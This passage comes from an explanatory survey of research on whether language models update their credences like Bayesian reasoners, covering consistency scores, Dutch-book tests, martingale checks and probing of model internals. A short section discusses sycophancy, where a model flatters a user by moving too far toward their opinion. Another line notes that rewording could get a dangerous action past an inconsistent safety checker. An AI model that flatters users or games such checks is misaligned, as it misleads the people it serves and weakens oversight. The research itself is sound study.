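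The correlation can be high even when the updates are the wrong size, because correlation ignores scale. A program that always changes its log-odds by half the correct amount has a BCC of exactly 1, although it would raise the clinic's 30% to 46% instead of 63%. Imran and colleagues chose a correlation because the obvious alternative, the average squared difference between expected and observed updates, has a worse flaw. A model that gives every token the same probability has expected and observed updates of zero, so it gets a perfect score.

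The gradient is also hard to interpret because it equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the spread of the model's updates to the spread they should have had. The largest Qwen model had a gradient of 0.48, from a correlation of 0.74 and a ratio of 0.65. Its updates were therefore about 65% as spread out as they should have been, and scatter accounts for the rest of the gradient's shortfall from 1. The researchers could not explain why the updates were too small, but they found that the gradient was lower when the evidence was less probable text.

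All these models were trained only to predict text, without the further training that chatbots receive. An earlier study by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect that the study's measure of error penalises more confident models.

Chatbots can state the probabilities directly, but their answers may be too extreme for a useful test. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that the posteriors of GPT-4o and Claude in a scenario about pilots were close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. In a related experiment, however, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite, because the models gave the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. An infinite ratio gives a posterior of 100% from any prior above zero, so agreement in these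 cases can't show whether a model gives its prior the right weight.

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) use a measure that does detect updates of the wrong size. The measure, called the information processing gap, is how far a model's posterior deviates from the Bayesian one. According to Filbry and colleagues, Chen's team calculates the Bayesian posterior from the model's own prior and likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses, and measures the distance by KL divergence. The program that moves from 30% to 46% would have a gap of about 0.06, despite its perfect BCC. Chen and colleagues tried several ways for models to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. A result about consistency therefore applies to a model together with a particular way of taking in evidence.

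Consistency can also decline during a long exchange. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) measured the BCC of three open models round by round in games with hidden information. In the simplest game, an opponent of one of two types repeatedly chooses A or B. The researchers knew how often each type chooses A, so they calculated the expected updates from these frequencies instead of asking the model for likelihoods. The test therefore compares the model partly with itself and partly with a known answer.

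At first, probes gave credences that followed Bayes' rule more closely than the credences the models stated. But the BCC of the probe readings fell below half its starting value by round 10. It fell that far by the third turn in a version of poker and in a word game with a hidden impostor. In Llama 3.1 70B, the updates were about the right size in early rounds and too small later, possibly because the network tracks the share of A's instead of their number. Each new A changes the share less than the one before, whereas Bayes' rule gives every A the same likelihood ratio.

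### Bets that lose whatever happens

Researchers can also find inconsistencies without asking for likelihoods, by looking for a Dutch book. This is a set of bets that each look fair to the person who accepts them but together lose money whatever happens. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026. In another, it gave an 88% chance that China would not. At these odds, a ticket that pays $100 if China acts would cost $35, and one that pays $100 if it doesn't would cost $88. Buying both would cost $123 and return $100, a loss of $23 either way.

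Filbry and colleagues looked for such bets with questions from ForecastBench and variations on them. They tested three rules with ten scenarios each. These are examples of Gemini's answers in separate conversations:

| Rule | One question | Related question |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | China blockades Taiwan: 35% | China does not: 88% |
| A broader event is at least as probable as a narrower one | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbas: 60% | At least 75%: 80% |
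| Rewording does not change the probability | At least 1,000 deaths in an India–Pakistan conflict: 3% | Death toll reaches four figures: 10% |

A violation of any of these rules allows a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In the Donbas case, a bookmaker sells the model a ticket that pays $100 if Russia controls "at least 75%" for $80, and buys from it a $100 ticket on "at least 70%" for $60. The model is $20 down and can't win it back, because the ticket it sold pays out whenever the one it bought does. If Russia controls 72%, only the ticket it sold pays out, and the model loses another $100.

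When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. It also fell markedly for the older Qwen 2.5 32B, which has no reasoning mode. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no common set of beliefs that persists between conversations.

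The high rate across conversations partly reflects how strict the test is. The researchers counted every violation, however small, because a bookmaker can profit from even a small one by multiplying the stakes. But they also drew the answers at random, at a temperature of 0.7, so a model asked the same question twice could give different answers and fail. The rule about broader events is especially easy to break by chance, because each scenario has six thresholds, which make 15 pairs, and a single pair in the wrong order breaks the rule. One of the rewordings also changed the meaning, since courts can "block" postal voting restrictions temporarily without "striking down" the rules.

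Repeating each question separates chance from systematic incoherence. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, combined repeated judgements with identities, which are equations that coherent probabilities must satisfy. One well-known identity is

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

If a model's judgements were coherent apart from random errors that average zero, the two sides would agree on average. The researchers found systematic deviations that resembled those of people, so such errors alone do not explain the incoherence of the models they tested.

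The low rate within one conversation shows only that the model can keep a set of numbers coherent. A model that has just answered 35% can subtract this from 100% and answer 65%, without consulting any belief about Taiwan. Even if its first answer is a poor guess, the later ones will be consistent with it. The model would pass such a test even if it gave quite different numbers in a new conversation.

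The fair setting depends on how people will use the model. A scientist who gives a model all the evidence in one conversation, as in the ProteinWorld tests, mainly needs coherence within that conversation. A safety system that estimates the harm of each proposed action in a new conversation needs coherence across conversations, or someone could get a dangerous action approved by rewording it. Separate conversations also better test whether a model has one credence in a claim, but they make comparisons with people unfair because people remember their earlier answers.

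### Why a rational agent cannot expect to change its mind

An agent that follows Bayes' rule can expect new evidence to change its credence, but not in a direction it can predict. If it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it should already be more confident today. In the clinic, 38% of visitors test positive and 62% test negative, and the average of the two posteriors is the prior:

0.38 × 0.632 + 0.62 × 0.097 = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30

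This holds for any evidence with possible results e:

Σ P(e) × P(H | e) = Σ P(H and e) = P(H)

This equation, called the martingale property, can be used to test a system without knowing the correct answer. Researchers can ask the system for its credence before the evidence, the probability of each possible result, and its credence after each result. They can then check whether the average of the later credences, weighted by the probabilities of the results, equals the initial credence. Yamin and colleagues included such a check in their tests of whether models act on their stated probabilities. They point out that a decision-maker can truly hold, and act on, beliefs that aren't fully consistent.

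Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the property to predictions. In their example, a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to generate the other 50. The generated patients contain no new information, so if the model predicts that 60% of patients will recover, its average prediction must still be 60% after it has generated twenty more. If the average changes, the model is updating on its own generated data as if it were new evidence.

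The researchers derived two checks: the average generated value must be the same at every position in the sequence, and an early value must be equally related to all later ones. They gave models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the results of 50 tosses of a biased coin and had them generate more. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian program over 25 further tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent over 100 tosses. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve.

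Long sequences are a harsh test because small faults accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian behaviour at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. For this reason, Falck and colleagues kept most of their sequences short, and they still concluded that the models they tested do not learn from examples in a prompt in a Bayesian way.

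*LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) later narrowed this conclusion. It accepts that language models violate the martingale property but argues, in Filbry and colleagues' summary, that they are Bayesian only on average over the different orders in which a prompt could present the evidence. A doctor who enters a patient's results once, in one order, doesn't benefit from this averaging, but a developer could shuffle the evidence, repeat the question and average the answers.

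Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test from coins to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view, and recorded the token probabilities of the options. The average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five answers from separate conversations removed most of the drift, and fine-tuning the model to avoid drift also reduced it without lowering accuracy.

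Kim and colleagues acknowledge that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient to show that it holds. Even the full property would show little here, because a program can satisfy it without reading the question. For example, a program could pick each answer with probability equal to that answer's share of its past answers. After answering "A" three times and "B" once, it would pick "A" with probability 3/4 and "B" with probability 1/4. A program that always follows this rule satisfies the martingale property exactly.

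### Entrenchment and overreaction

The martingale property also applies to a large set of unrelated questions. If updates are unpredictable, a high prior should be followed by a rise as often as by a fall of the same size. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test this by fitting a line to many pairs of prior and posterior:

posterior − prior = M × prior + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. A positive score means high credences tend to rise further and low ones to fall, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. A negative score means credences tend to move towards the middle, as they do when a model overreacts to new information. With a score of 0.1, the change in credence from a prior of 90% is on average 4 percentage points higher than the change from a prior of 50%.

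The study measured how beliefs changed while six models reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. GPT-4o read the reasoning and estimated the credence expressed at each step. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated each other about forecasting questions, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

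In forecasting, set-ups with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. On the fitted line for step-by-step reasoning, a score of 0.04 corresponded to forecasts worse than always answering 50%. This supports using the score where no outcomes are available, such as for the forum opinions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers did not systematically study models trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

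The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin derived a test for a stream of credences from the same property. They compare two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in credence. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian, the expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. For a single update from p to a new credence q, the proof takes two lines, where E means the expected value and E[q] = p by the martingale property:

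E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²
p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p²

The test relies on the fact that movement should, on average, be matched by a reduction in uncertainty. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 70% and back, twice, has a movement of 4 × 0.2² = 0.16 but is as uncertain as at the start. One such stream could be bad luck, but if movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty on average across many streams, the forecaster is overreacting.

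The table applies the test to four programs that see the clinic's actual test results:

| Program | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule from a prior of 30% | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Overreacts (squares the likelihood ratio) | 0.171 | 0.152 |
| Underreacts (takes its square root) | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| Follows Bayes' rule from a prior of 60% | 0.092 | 0.070 |

The last program updates perfectly but has as much excess movement as the one that overreacts. Its credence falls from 60% to 49% on average because healthy visitors are more common than its prior implies. The martingale property holds when averages are weighted by the agent's own probabilities, but researchers average over real cases, so a violation may come from either the updates or the priors.

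The Martingale Score has the same ambiguity. If the events to which a model first gives 60% happen 70% of the time, good reasoning should raise those credences, and the model will look entrenched. Poor forecasts make this explanation less plausible for the forecasting questions, but nobody can check it for contested opinions.

### How noise imitates overreaction

Both tests also assume that researchers can measure credences exactly, but models give different answers to the same question from one run to the next. Suppose a rational agent's true priors have a variance of 0.04 across questions, which is a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Each report adds an independent random error with a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 10 points. An error in the reported prior raises the prior and lowers the apparent update by the same amount. True updates are unrelated to the prior,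 so this error alone determines the slope:

M = −0.01 / (0.04 + 0.01) = −0.2

Although the agent is perfectly rational, a reported prior 10 points above average predicts an update 2 points below average. This happens because of regression to the mean. Reports that are too high by chance before the agent sees the evidence are usually less so afterwards.

The same noise adds 0.02 to the expected movement, 0.01 from the report before the evidence and 0.01 from the report after it, but doesn't change the expected reduction in uncertainty. This added movement is about as large as the excess movement of the clinic program that squares the likelihood ratio.

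Researchers can reduce the problem by asking each question several times. Averaging ten independent reports shrinks the noise variance to 0.001 and the false slope to about −0.02. They can also ask for the prior twice, using one answer to predict the update and the other to calculate it. The errors in the two answers are then unrelated, so a rational agent has an expected slope of zero.

Noise of this kind pushes the slope down, so it cannot explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and the true entrenchment may have been stronger than they measured. But the noise could contribute to the low gradients that Imran and colleagues found, because random errors in the expected updates flatten a fitted line.

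In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrected both tests for noise and still found overreaction. They had five leading models choose batches of experiments from seven collections of real results, such as measurements of proteins and catalysts. After each batch, the model saw the results and planned the next batch. Another language model read this reasoning and estimated how likely the first model considered each option, such as a particular ingredient, to be part of the best candidate.

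The models' beliefs moved too much at every step, most of all after the first batch of results. This happened whether the prompt gave the real chemical names, generic labels or no chemical information. Beliefs inferred from the experiments the models chose agreed fairly well with the beliefs in their written reasoning (correlation 0.76). Wrong priors could account for some of the movement, especially at the first step, when the models had no earlier results to use.

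This finding does not contradict the one about entrenchment, because He and colleagues studied models that were thinking without new evidence from outside, whereas these models received new data at every step. The strength of the evidence may matter too. According to Akke and colleagues, people who draw inferences from cards overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, and language models also overreact to weak signals. A single overreaction score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to a different kind of evidence.

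### Deference and flattery

A user's opinion is evidence, but models often handle it badly. When a model becomes more confident in a claim because the user believes it, the change may be sycophancy, or it may be a sensible update, since people are often right about things they know. Counting how often a model changes its answer cannot distinguish the two.

*BASIL* (2025) compares the posterior a model reports with the Bayesian posterior calculated from the model's own prior. Suppose a model gives a claim a 50% chance of being true. It also estimates that a user would assert the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the user's assertion justifies a rise to 67%. If the model reports 90%, only 17 points of the 40-point rise are justified. If it still reports 50%, it has not updated on evidence that is relevant by its own estimates.

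A model that updates too far toward a user's opinion may be flattering the user, or it may overreact to all evidence, including laboratory results. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can attribute the same opinion to someone outside the conversation and tell the model that this person is as reliable as the user. If the model updates too far only when the opinion is the user's, flattery is the likelier explanation.

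A flattering model could also pass the consistency check if its likelihoods overstated the user's reliability. If it started with a prior of 50% and estimated that the user would assert the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 10% if it were false, a posterior of 90% would be coherent. To find the mistake, researchers would need to know how often users are right. *Resist and Update* avoids this problem by stating the user's reliability in the prompt, but that is only possible in an artificial task.

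### Coherent but wrong

These tests check only consistency, and a perfectly consistent model can still be wrong about the world. For example, a program that gives every claim a 50% chance and treats all evidence as equally probable whether the claim is true or false would pass almost any of them. Its posterior follows from its prior and likelihoods, its average credence doesn't drift, and its movement and reduction in uncertainty are both zero. Training a model to do well on these tests could push it towards such answers unless the training also rewarded accuracy.

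More consistent updates can even make a model less useful. Chen and colleagues found that the models' non-Bayesian rules of thumb often led to better results on practical tasks than exact Bayesian calculation from the models' own probabilities. They conclude that those probabilities describe the world inaccurately. Suppose a model has learned from experience that a positive test at the clinic means about a 60% chance of illness, but states, when asked, that only 2% of healthy people test positive. With a prior of 30% and a detection rate of 80%, exact calculation gives 94%. The model's inconsistent answer of 60% is much closer to the true 63%, so forcing it to follow its own likelihoods would make its answer less accurate.

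## Telling Bayesian computation from imitation of its results

A system can give the correct posterior without computing it. Suppose a program for the clinic stores only two numbers and outputs 63% after every positive test and 10% after every negative one. While 30% of visitors have the condition, this lookup program is perfectly calibrated and matches the reference posterior exactly. Then the base rate falls to 5%. Of 1,000 visitors, 230 now test positive and only 40 of those are ill, so the correct posterior after a positive test is 17%, but the program still outputs 63%.

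Whether the program ever updated depends on what "genuine" updating means:

| Possible meaning | The lookup program |
|---|---|
| Correct answers in familiar cases | Passes |
| Correct answers when the prior or the likelihoods change | Fails, with 63% instead of 17% |
| Internal states that carry the prior and posterior and determine the answer | Fails, because it stores no prior |

Changing the likelihoods also exposes the program. If the clinic buys a test with a false positive rate of 5% instead of 20%, the posterior after a positive result should be 87% at the original base rate.

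The requirement about internal states has to include the prior. Otherwise the lookup program would meet it, because its stored 63% is an internal state that equals the posterior and determines the answer. In a program that calculates, an engineer could find where the base rate is stored, overwrite 30% with 5%, and watch the output change to 17%, but the lookup program has no stored base rate to overwrite.

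Changing the numbers does not catch every imitation. A system could look up its answers in a table that covers every combination of base rate, detection rate and false positive rate in whole percentages. The table would need about 1.9 million entries, and the system would pass any test that used whole percentages. To rule this out, researchers need tasks with too many cases to store, or a way to look inside the system.

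### Transfer tests in the study of perception

Psychologists faced this problem before AI researchers did. Many experiments compare people's performance with an ideal Bayesian observer's. *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception* (Maloney and Mamassian, 2009) argues that a close match is necessary for Bayesian processing but only weak evidence of it. The paper shows that a process with little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory can combine visual cues almost optimally. *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020) describes this alternative as one that learns by trial and error and keeps a separate table for each pairing of prior and likelihood.

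Maloney and Mamassian proposed transfer tests to tell Bayesian computation from imitation of its results. After people have learned a prior, the experimenter changes the level of noise in what they see. Someone who combines prior and likelihood should adjust at once, while someone who relies on a table of learned responses first needs feedback at the new noise level.

Kiryakova and colleagues ran such a test with 26 people, who had to locate a hidden octopus along a line. Eight dots scattered around its true position served as evidence. White and black octopuses tended to appear in different places, one colour within a narrow region (a standard deviation of 1% of the screen's width) and the other within a wider one (2.5%). The ideal estimate is a weighted average of the centre of the dots and the octopus's usual place:

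weight on the dots = prior variance / (prior variance + dot variance / 8)

For the narrow region, the dots should get 47% of the weight when their standard deviation is 3% of the screen's width, and 18% when it is 6%. Participants practised with smaller scatters for three blocks of 300 trials before the 6% scatter appeared. They did not rely on the 6% dots significantly less than on the 3% dots. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that the two regions differed in width. These participants put less weight on the more scattered dots, but still far more than the ideal observer would.

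An earlier experiment by Sato and Kording (2014) found transfer in a simpler task, in which people learned one prior at a time. So people who fail a transfer test may be unable to combine a prior with a likelihood, or they may not have learned the prior well enough. Stating the new base rate in a language model's prompt removes much of this ambiguity.

These experiments stem from a dispute over how to interpret Bayesian models of the mind. On a modest interpretation, people behave as if they applied Bayes' rule, which serves only as a benchmark. On a stronger one, the brain represents priors and likelihoods and combines them. Critics such as Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis object that researchers can fit a Bayesian model to almost any behaviour by choosing suitable priors, likelihoods and goals after seeing the behaviour. Defenders reply that the models describe the problem the mind solves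 without specifying the mechanism.

In an earlier essay, *Statistical Decision Theory and Biological Vision*, Maloney points out that recommending Bayesian theory as a "language" for describing vision is very different from proposing a specific hypothesis about how vision works. Maloney and Mamassian find it unclear whether the stronger reading is even meaningful, and offer transfer tests as a first step towards making it testable. AI researchers can go further, because they can copy a network, change one part of it and run it again on the same question.

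### Tasks with too many hypotheses to memorise

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, designed tasks that a network cannot solve by looking up answers in a stored table. They call the tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels" because they test a network under controlled conditions where the exact posterior is known at every step. They trained small transformers, most with just under 3 million weights, from scratch on each task.

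In the pairing task, each of 20 inputs has a different partner among 20 outputs. The network receives the pairs one at a time and predicts the partner of the next input. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible sets of pairs, and training covers a tiny fraction of them. Bayes' rule gives zero probability to outputs already paired and equal probability to the rest. After 12 pairs, each of the eight remaining outputs has a probability of 1/8.

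The main measure was entropy, which expresses the uncertainty of a distribution in bits:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Eight equally likely partners give an entropy of 3 bits, and four give 2 bits. On 2,000 new sets of pairs, the network's entropy differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average. Different forecasts can have the same entropy, as 63% and 37% for the same event do, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions and found a KL divergence of about 0.0008.

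The tracking task requires more than crossing out options. A hidden state moves at random among five possibilities and produces one of five symbols at each step. To follow it, a Bayesian first adjusts its credences for possible movement and then applies the likelihoods:

new credence in s ∝ P(symbol | s) × Σ P(s | r) × old credence in r

The sum runs over all previous states r, and "∝" means the results still need rescaling to sum to 1. In the clinic, suppose a patient has a 63% chance of being ill, a quarter of ill patients recover each week, and nobody else falls ill. A week later the probability of illness is 47%, and a new positive test raises it to 78%.

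Each sequence has new probabilities for the movements and symbols, which the network receives at the start. The tracking task is therefore a transfer test every time. The researchers also tested sequences longer than any in training, and compared the full network with one that lacked attention in its top two layers. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier parts of its input. The table gives the average error in entropy, in bits:

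| Sequence length | Full network | No attention in top two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps (as in training) | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 steps | 0.0125 | 0.56 |
| 50 steps | 0.029 | 1.79 |

Rather like the lookup program, the restricted network is almost perfect on familiar lengths and badly wrong beyond them. The full network's error also grows, by a factor of nearly 400, but smoothly, with no jump at step 20. Agarwal and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the network learned a general procedure instead of a calculation specific to 20 steps. The procedure may not be exactly Bayes' rule at every length. *Universal priors* (2026), a study of a different statistical task, found that a transformer given longer inputs than in training behaved in line with the paper's theory of a modified posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power.

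The precision also depends on the details of training. When Agarwal and colleagues compared network designs, a transformer of about the same size had an error of 0.049 bits on the tracking task:

| Design | Pairing error (bits) | Tracking error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba (updates a memory, choosing what to keep) | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM (an older design with a simpler memory) | 0.009 | 0.411 |
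| Plain network without attention or memory | 1.85 | 0.40 |

The LSTM nearly matched the posterior in the pairing task but did no better than the plain network at tracking. So a network can succeed at pairing by remembering which partners are taken, without any wider ability to update, and the tracking results are better evidence of whether it has that ability.

### What a matching posterior proves

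Successful training should make a network's outputs closely match a Bayesian's, whatever happens inside the network. Feder and Urbanke (2026) show in *Learning Source Structure* that, on data like those in training, a predictor's expected log loss equals that of a Bayesian who knows how the data arise plus the average KL divergence between their predictions. Training therefore pushes every sufficiently flexible network towards the Bayesian outputs. As they warn, "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation."

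A better test is whether a network makes the same mistakes as a Bayesian with the same assumptions. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol stands for a pair of values that change independently. They then scrambled the symbols, which made the assumption of independence false. A Bayesian that keeps this assumption cannot learn the true pattern, however long the sequence. Feder and Urbanke calculated that it would keep losing 2.24 bits per prediction compared with a forecaster who knows the source. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian program's loss was 2.30 bits and the transformer's was 2.31.

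Another test changed the rules for one or both values midway through the sequence without any signal. The Bayesian program doesn't allow for such changes, so two should increase its loss twice as much as one. The predicted increase for two changes was 0.345 bits, and the transformer's was 0.350. This result is weaker evidence than the first, because any predictor that treats the two values separately and in the same way would show the same doubling.

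A table of correct answers from training could not reproduce these errors, so the results are strong evidence against memorisation. These results concern only outputs, but Agarwal and colleagues also examined the inside of their networks. In the pairing task, removing any single layer raised the error more than tenfold, and one component in the first layer mattered most. In later layers, the network's activity lay along a smooth curve ordered by the entropy of the posterior. They infer that the network first sets up the hypotheses, then eliminates those that conflict with the evidence, and then refines its confidence.

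Removing a layer shows that the network depends on it, but not what the layer computes. Mamba's success shows that more than one mechanism can produce nearly the same posterior. The evidence for a Bayesian mechanism in these networks is good, but weaker than the evidence for Bayesian outputs.

### Choosing between kinds of rule

Updating often means choosing between kinds of explanation as well as between individual hypotheses. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) extended the pairing task to test this. Half of the sequences used arbitrary pairs among 16 numbers. In the other half, each number's partner was a fixed distance ahead, counting in a circle.

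The first pair identifies the shift, if there is one, but is not evidence for or against there being one. The second pair is then certain under a shift and has a probability of 1/15 under an arbitrary pairing. If it fits the shift, the likelihood ratio is 15 and the probability of a shift rises from 50% to 94%. A third fitting pair multiplies the odds by 14, which raises the probability to 99.5%. The simpler kind of rule gains probability this quickly because it makes more definite predictions.

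A small transformer learned this well when the symbols kept their meanings. Its error in entropy was 0.12 bits, and its implied probability of a shift was off by 0.04 on average. When it saw several pairs that fitted a shift and then a contradictory one, its certainty collapsed in one step, as Bayes' rule requires.

When the researchers reshuffled the symbols for every sequence and supplied a key to their order, the network's error was 1.28 bits, compared with 0.009 bits when a single reshuffling stayed the same throughout training. A network with over a hundred times as many weights still had an error of 1.17 bits with the changing symbols. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever the symbols are called, so this is a failed transfer test. A network trained only to read the key did so perfectly, but one trained to read it and then add the shift was right 18.6% of the time.

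Other rules caused no such trouble, such as the rule that if A's partner is B, then B's partner is A. A network can check this without arithmetic, by looking for earlier appearances of a symbol, and the error was about 0.01 bits with or without reshuffling. But networks failed to detect rules of the form y = ax + b (with the numbers wrapping around at 17) even when the symbols were fixed, and a ninefold increase in network size made no difference.

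With reshuffled symbols, the network still eliminated used partners correctly, much as a Bayesian who had never considered shifts would. The failures therefore do not mean that the networks could not combine evidence. The network could not recognise that the data fitted a shift, so it could not assign the right likelihood. A network can update well over the hypotheses it can recognise and ignore others completely.

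### From small networks to large models

These experiments show that a transformer can learn to produce nearly exact posteriors, but they provide much less evidence about whether a large language model does so. The small networks trained on millions of examples of one task, with a prior that the researchers had chosen, whereas a language model trains on a changing mixture of texts for which nobody can write down a prior. Feder and Urbanke expect the correspondence with Bayes' rule to fail where training data do not come from a stable family of sources, because there is then no definite Bayesian predictor to imitate.

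Dalal and colleagues gave the task with reciprocal partners to five older language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models became less uncertain as evidence arrived, but their entropies were off by 0.55 to 1.07 bits. The comparison is harsh because the prompt told the models only that every number had a different partner, while the reference posterior assumed a 50% chance of the reciprocal rule. If all sets of pairs among 16 numbers were equally likely, the chance of a reciprocal set would be only about one in ten million. A model that stuck with arbitrary pairs could therefore have been updating correctly from a different prior. The researchers also had to estimate the models' probabilities from incomplete outputs, and they treat the size of the gap as only a rough indication.

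A companion paper, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), looked inside larger models such as Pythia, Llama and Qwen for the patterns seen in the small networks. In every model, the researchers found a direction in the last layer's activity that was related to the model's uncertainty about the next token. They then gave models lists of words labelled positive or negative and calculated a posterior for each list. As the evidence grew, the activity of some models moved along this direction roughly in line with changes in the posterior's uncertainty. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, however, the movement was unrelated to the posterior.

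In the crucial experiment, the researchers removed the uncertainty direction from five layers of Pythia-410M, a small language model, at once. The correlation between the activity and uncertainty fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the model's agreement with the correct posterior changed by less than 1%. They conclude that the pattern is a "representational trace" of inference and does not itself perform it.

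### Why reading a belief does not prove its use

Suppose researchers connect the clinic's lookup program to a language network, and the prompt states the new base rate of 5%. The network processes the prompt, so a probe can recover "5%" perfectly from the network's activity. The program still answers 63%, because it looks up its answer without using the information the probe found.

A probe can even do the updating itself, because the log posterior odds are just the log prior odds plus the log likelihood ratio. If a network stores these two terms separately and never adds them, a simple probe that learns to add them will appear to find a posterior in the network. This is a reason for caution about findings such as one described in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026), that a simple probe could read the posterior over hidden states from a transformer's activity.

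Researchers therefore also change the network's activity and see whether the answer changes as predicted. If it does, and a random change of the same size has no such effect, that is strong evidence that the network uses the information. A negative result is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a network may hold the same information in several places. For example, removing one direction from Pythia would have no effect if the model could get the information from another.

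### A language model tested from behaviour to mechanism

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, applied both methods to the flight-recommendation models of Qiu and colleagues. They compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B: one with no training on the task, an answer-trained version that learned from the customers' true choices, and a Bayes-trained version that learned from the recommendations of the Bayesian Assistant, a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. The last two differ only in the recommendations they learned from.

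The researchers set four requirements of increasing strictness. A Bayesian decision-maker should act like one, represent the right beliefs, use those beliefs, and turn them into a choice in the right way. The table gives one result for each:

| Requirement and measure | Bayes-trained | Answer-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Acts Bayesian: share of recommendations that match the Bayesian Assistant's | 0.84 | 0.69 |
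| Represents beliefs: KL divergence of the decoded prior (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Uses beliefs: accuracy after researchers change them (no response scores 0.50) | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Turns beliefs into choices: accuracy gained by using the exact formula instead (lower is better) | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The untrained model matched the Bayesian Assistant about as often as expected by chance. Reordering the evidence did not significantly affect either trained model, and three random customer choices lowered the accuracy of both, as expected. The Bayes-trained model also made more reasonable errors. When it was wrong, it gave the Bayesian Assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the answer-trained model. But both trained models were too decisive, giving their preferred flight an average probability of over 70%, while the Bayesian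 Assistant gave its own 46%.

The researchers trained probes to read what each model had inferred about the customer after four rounds (the prior for the last recommendation) and after five, as well as the size of the latest update. All three became readable in the middle layers of both trained models, and more clearly in the Bayes-trained one. The same probes recovered very little from the untrained model, so fine-tuning probably put the information there. However, a model's choices were no closer to the Bayesian ones when the probe read its beliefs more accurately.

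To test whether the model uses its estimate of the customer's preferences, the researchers averaged its activity over the 500 conversations in which the evidence most strongly suggested, for example, that the customer preferred long flights. They mixed this average into the model's activity in other conversations. With this added, the recommendation should change to a particular flight in some cases and stay the same in the rest. The score of 0.77 is the average of the success rates in these two groups, so a model that never changed its recommendation would get 0.50.

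The Bayes-trained model therefore responded to the new belief much of the time. Random activity of the same strength had hardly any effect. In the upper layers, researchers could still read the belief with probes, but changing it there no longer affected the recommendation.

The change had to cover eight layers and 33 tokens to work well. The researchers chose these settings for the Bayes-trained model, so the answer-trained model's 0.52 is weaker evidence that it ignores its beliefs. They also compared the edited model with a Bayesian Assistant that was certain of the customer's taste in one feature, so the experiment shows that the model follows the direction of a belief, but not that it gives a 60% credence less weight than a 90% one.

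**Choosing.** A Bayesian recommends the flight with the highest expected value, averaged over what the customer might want:

expected value of a flight = Σ P(preferences) × value of the flight given those preferences

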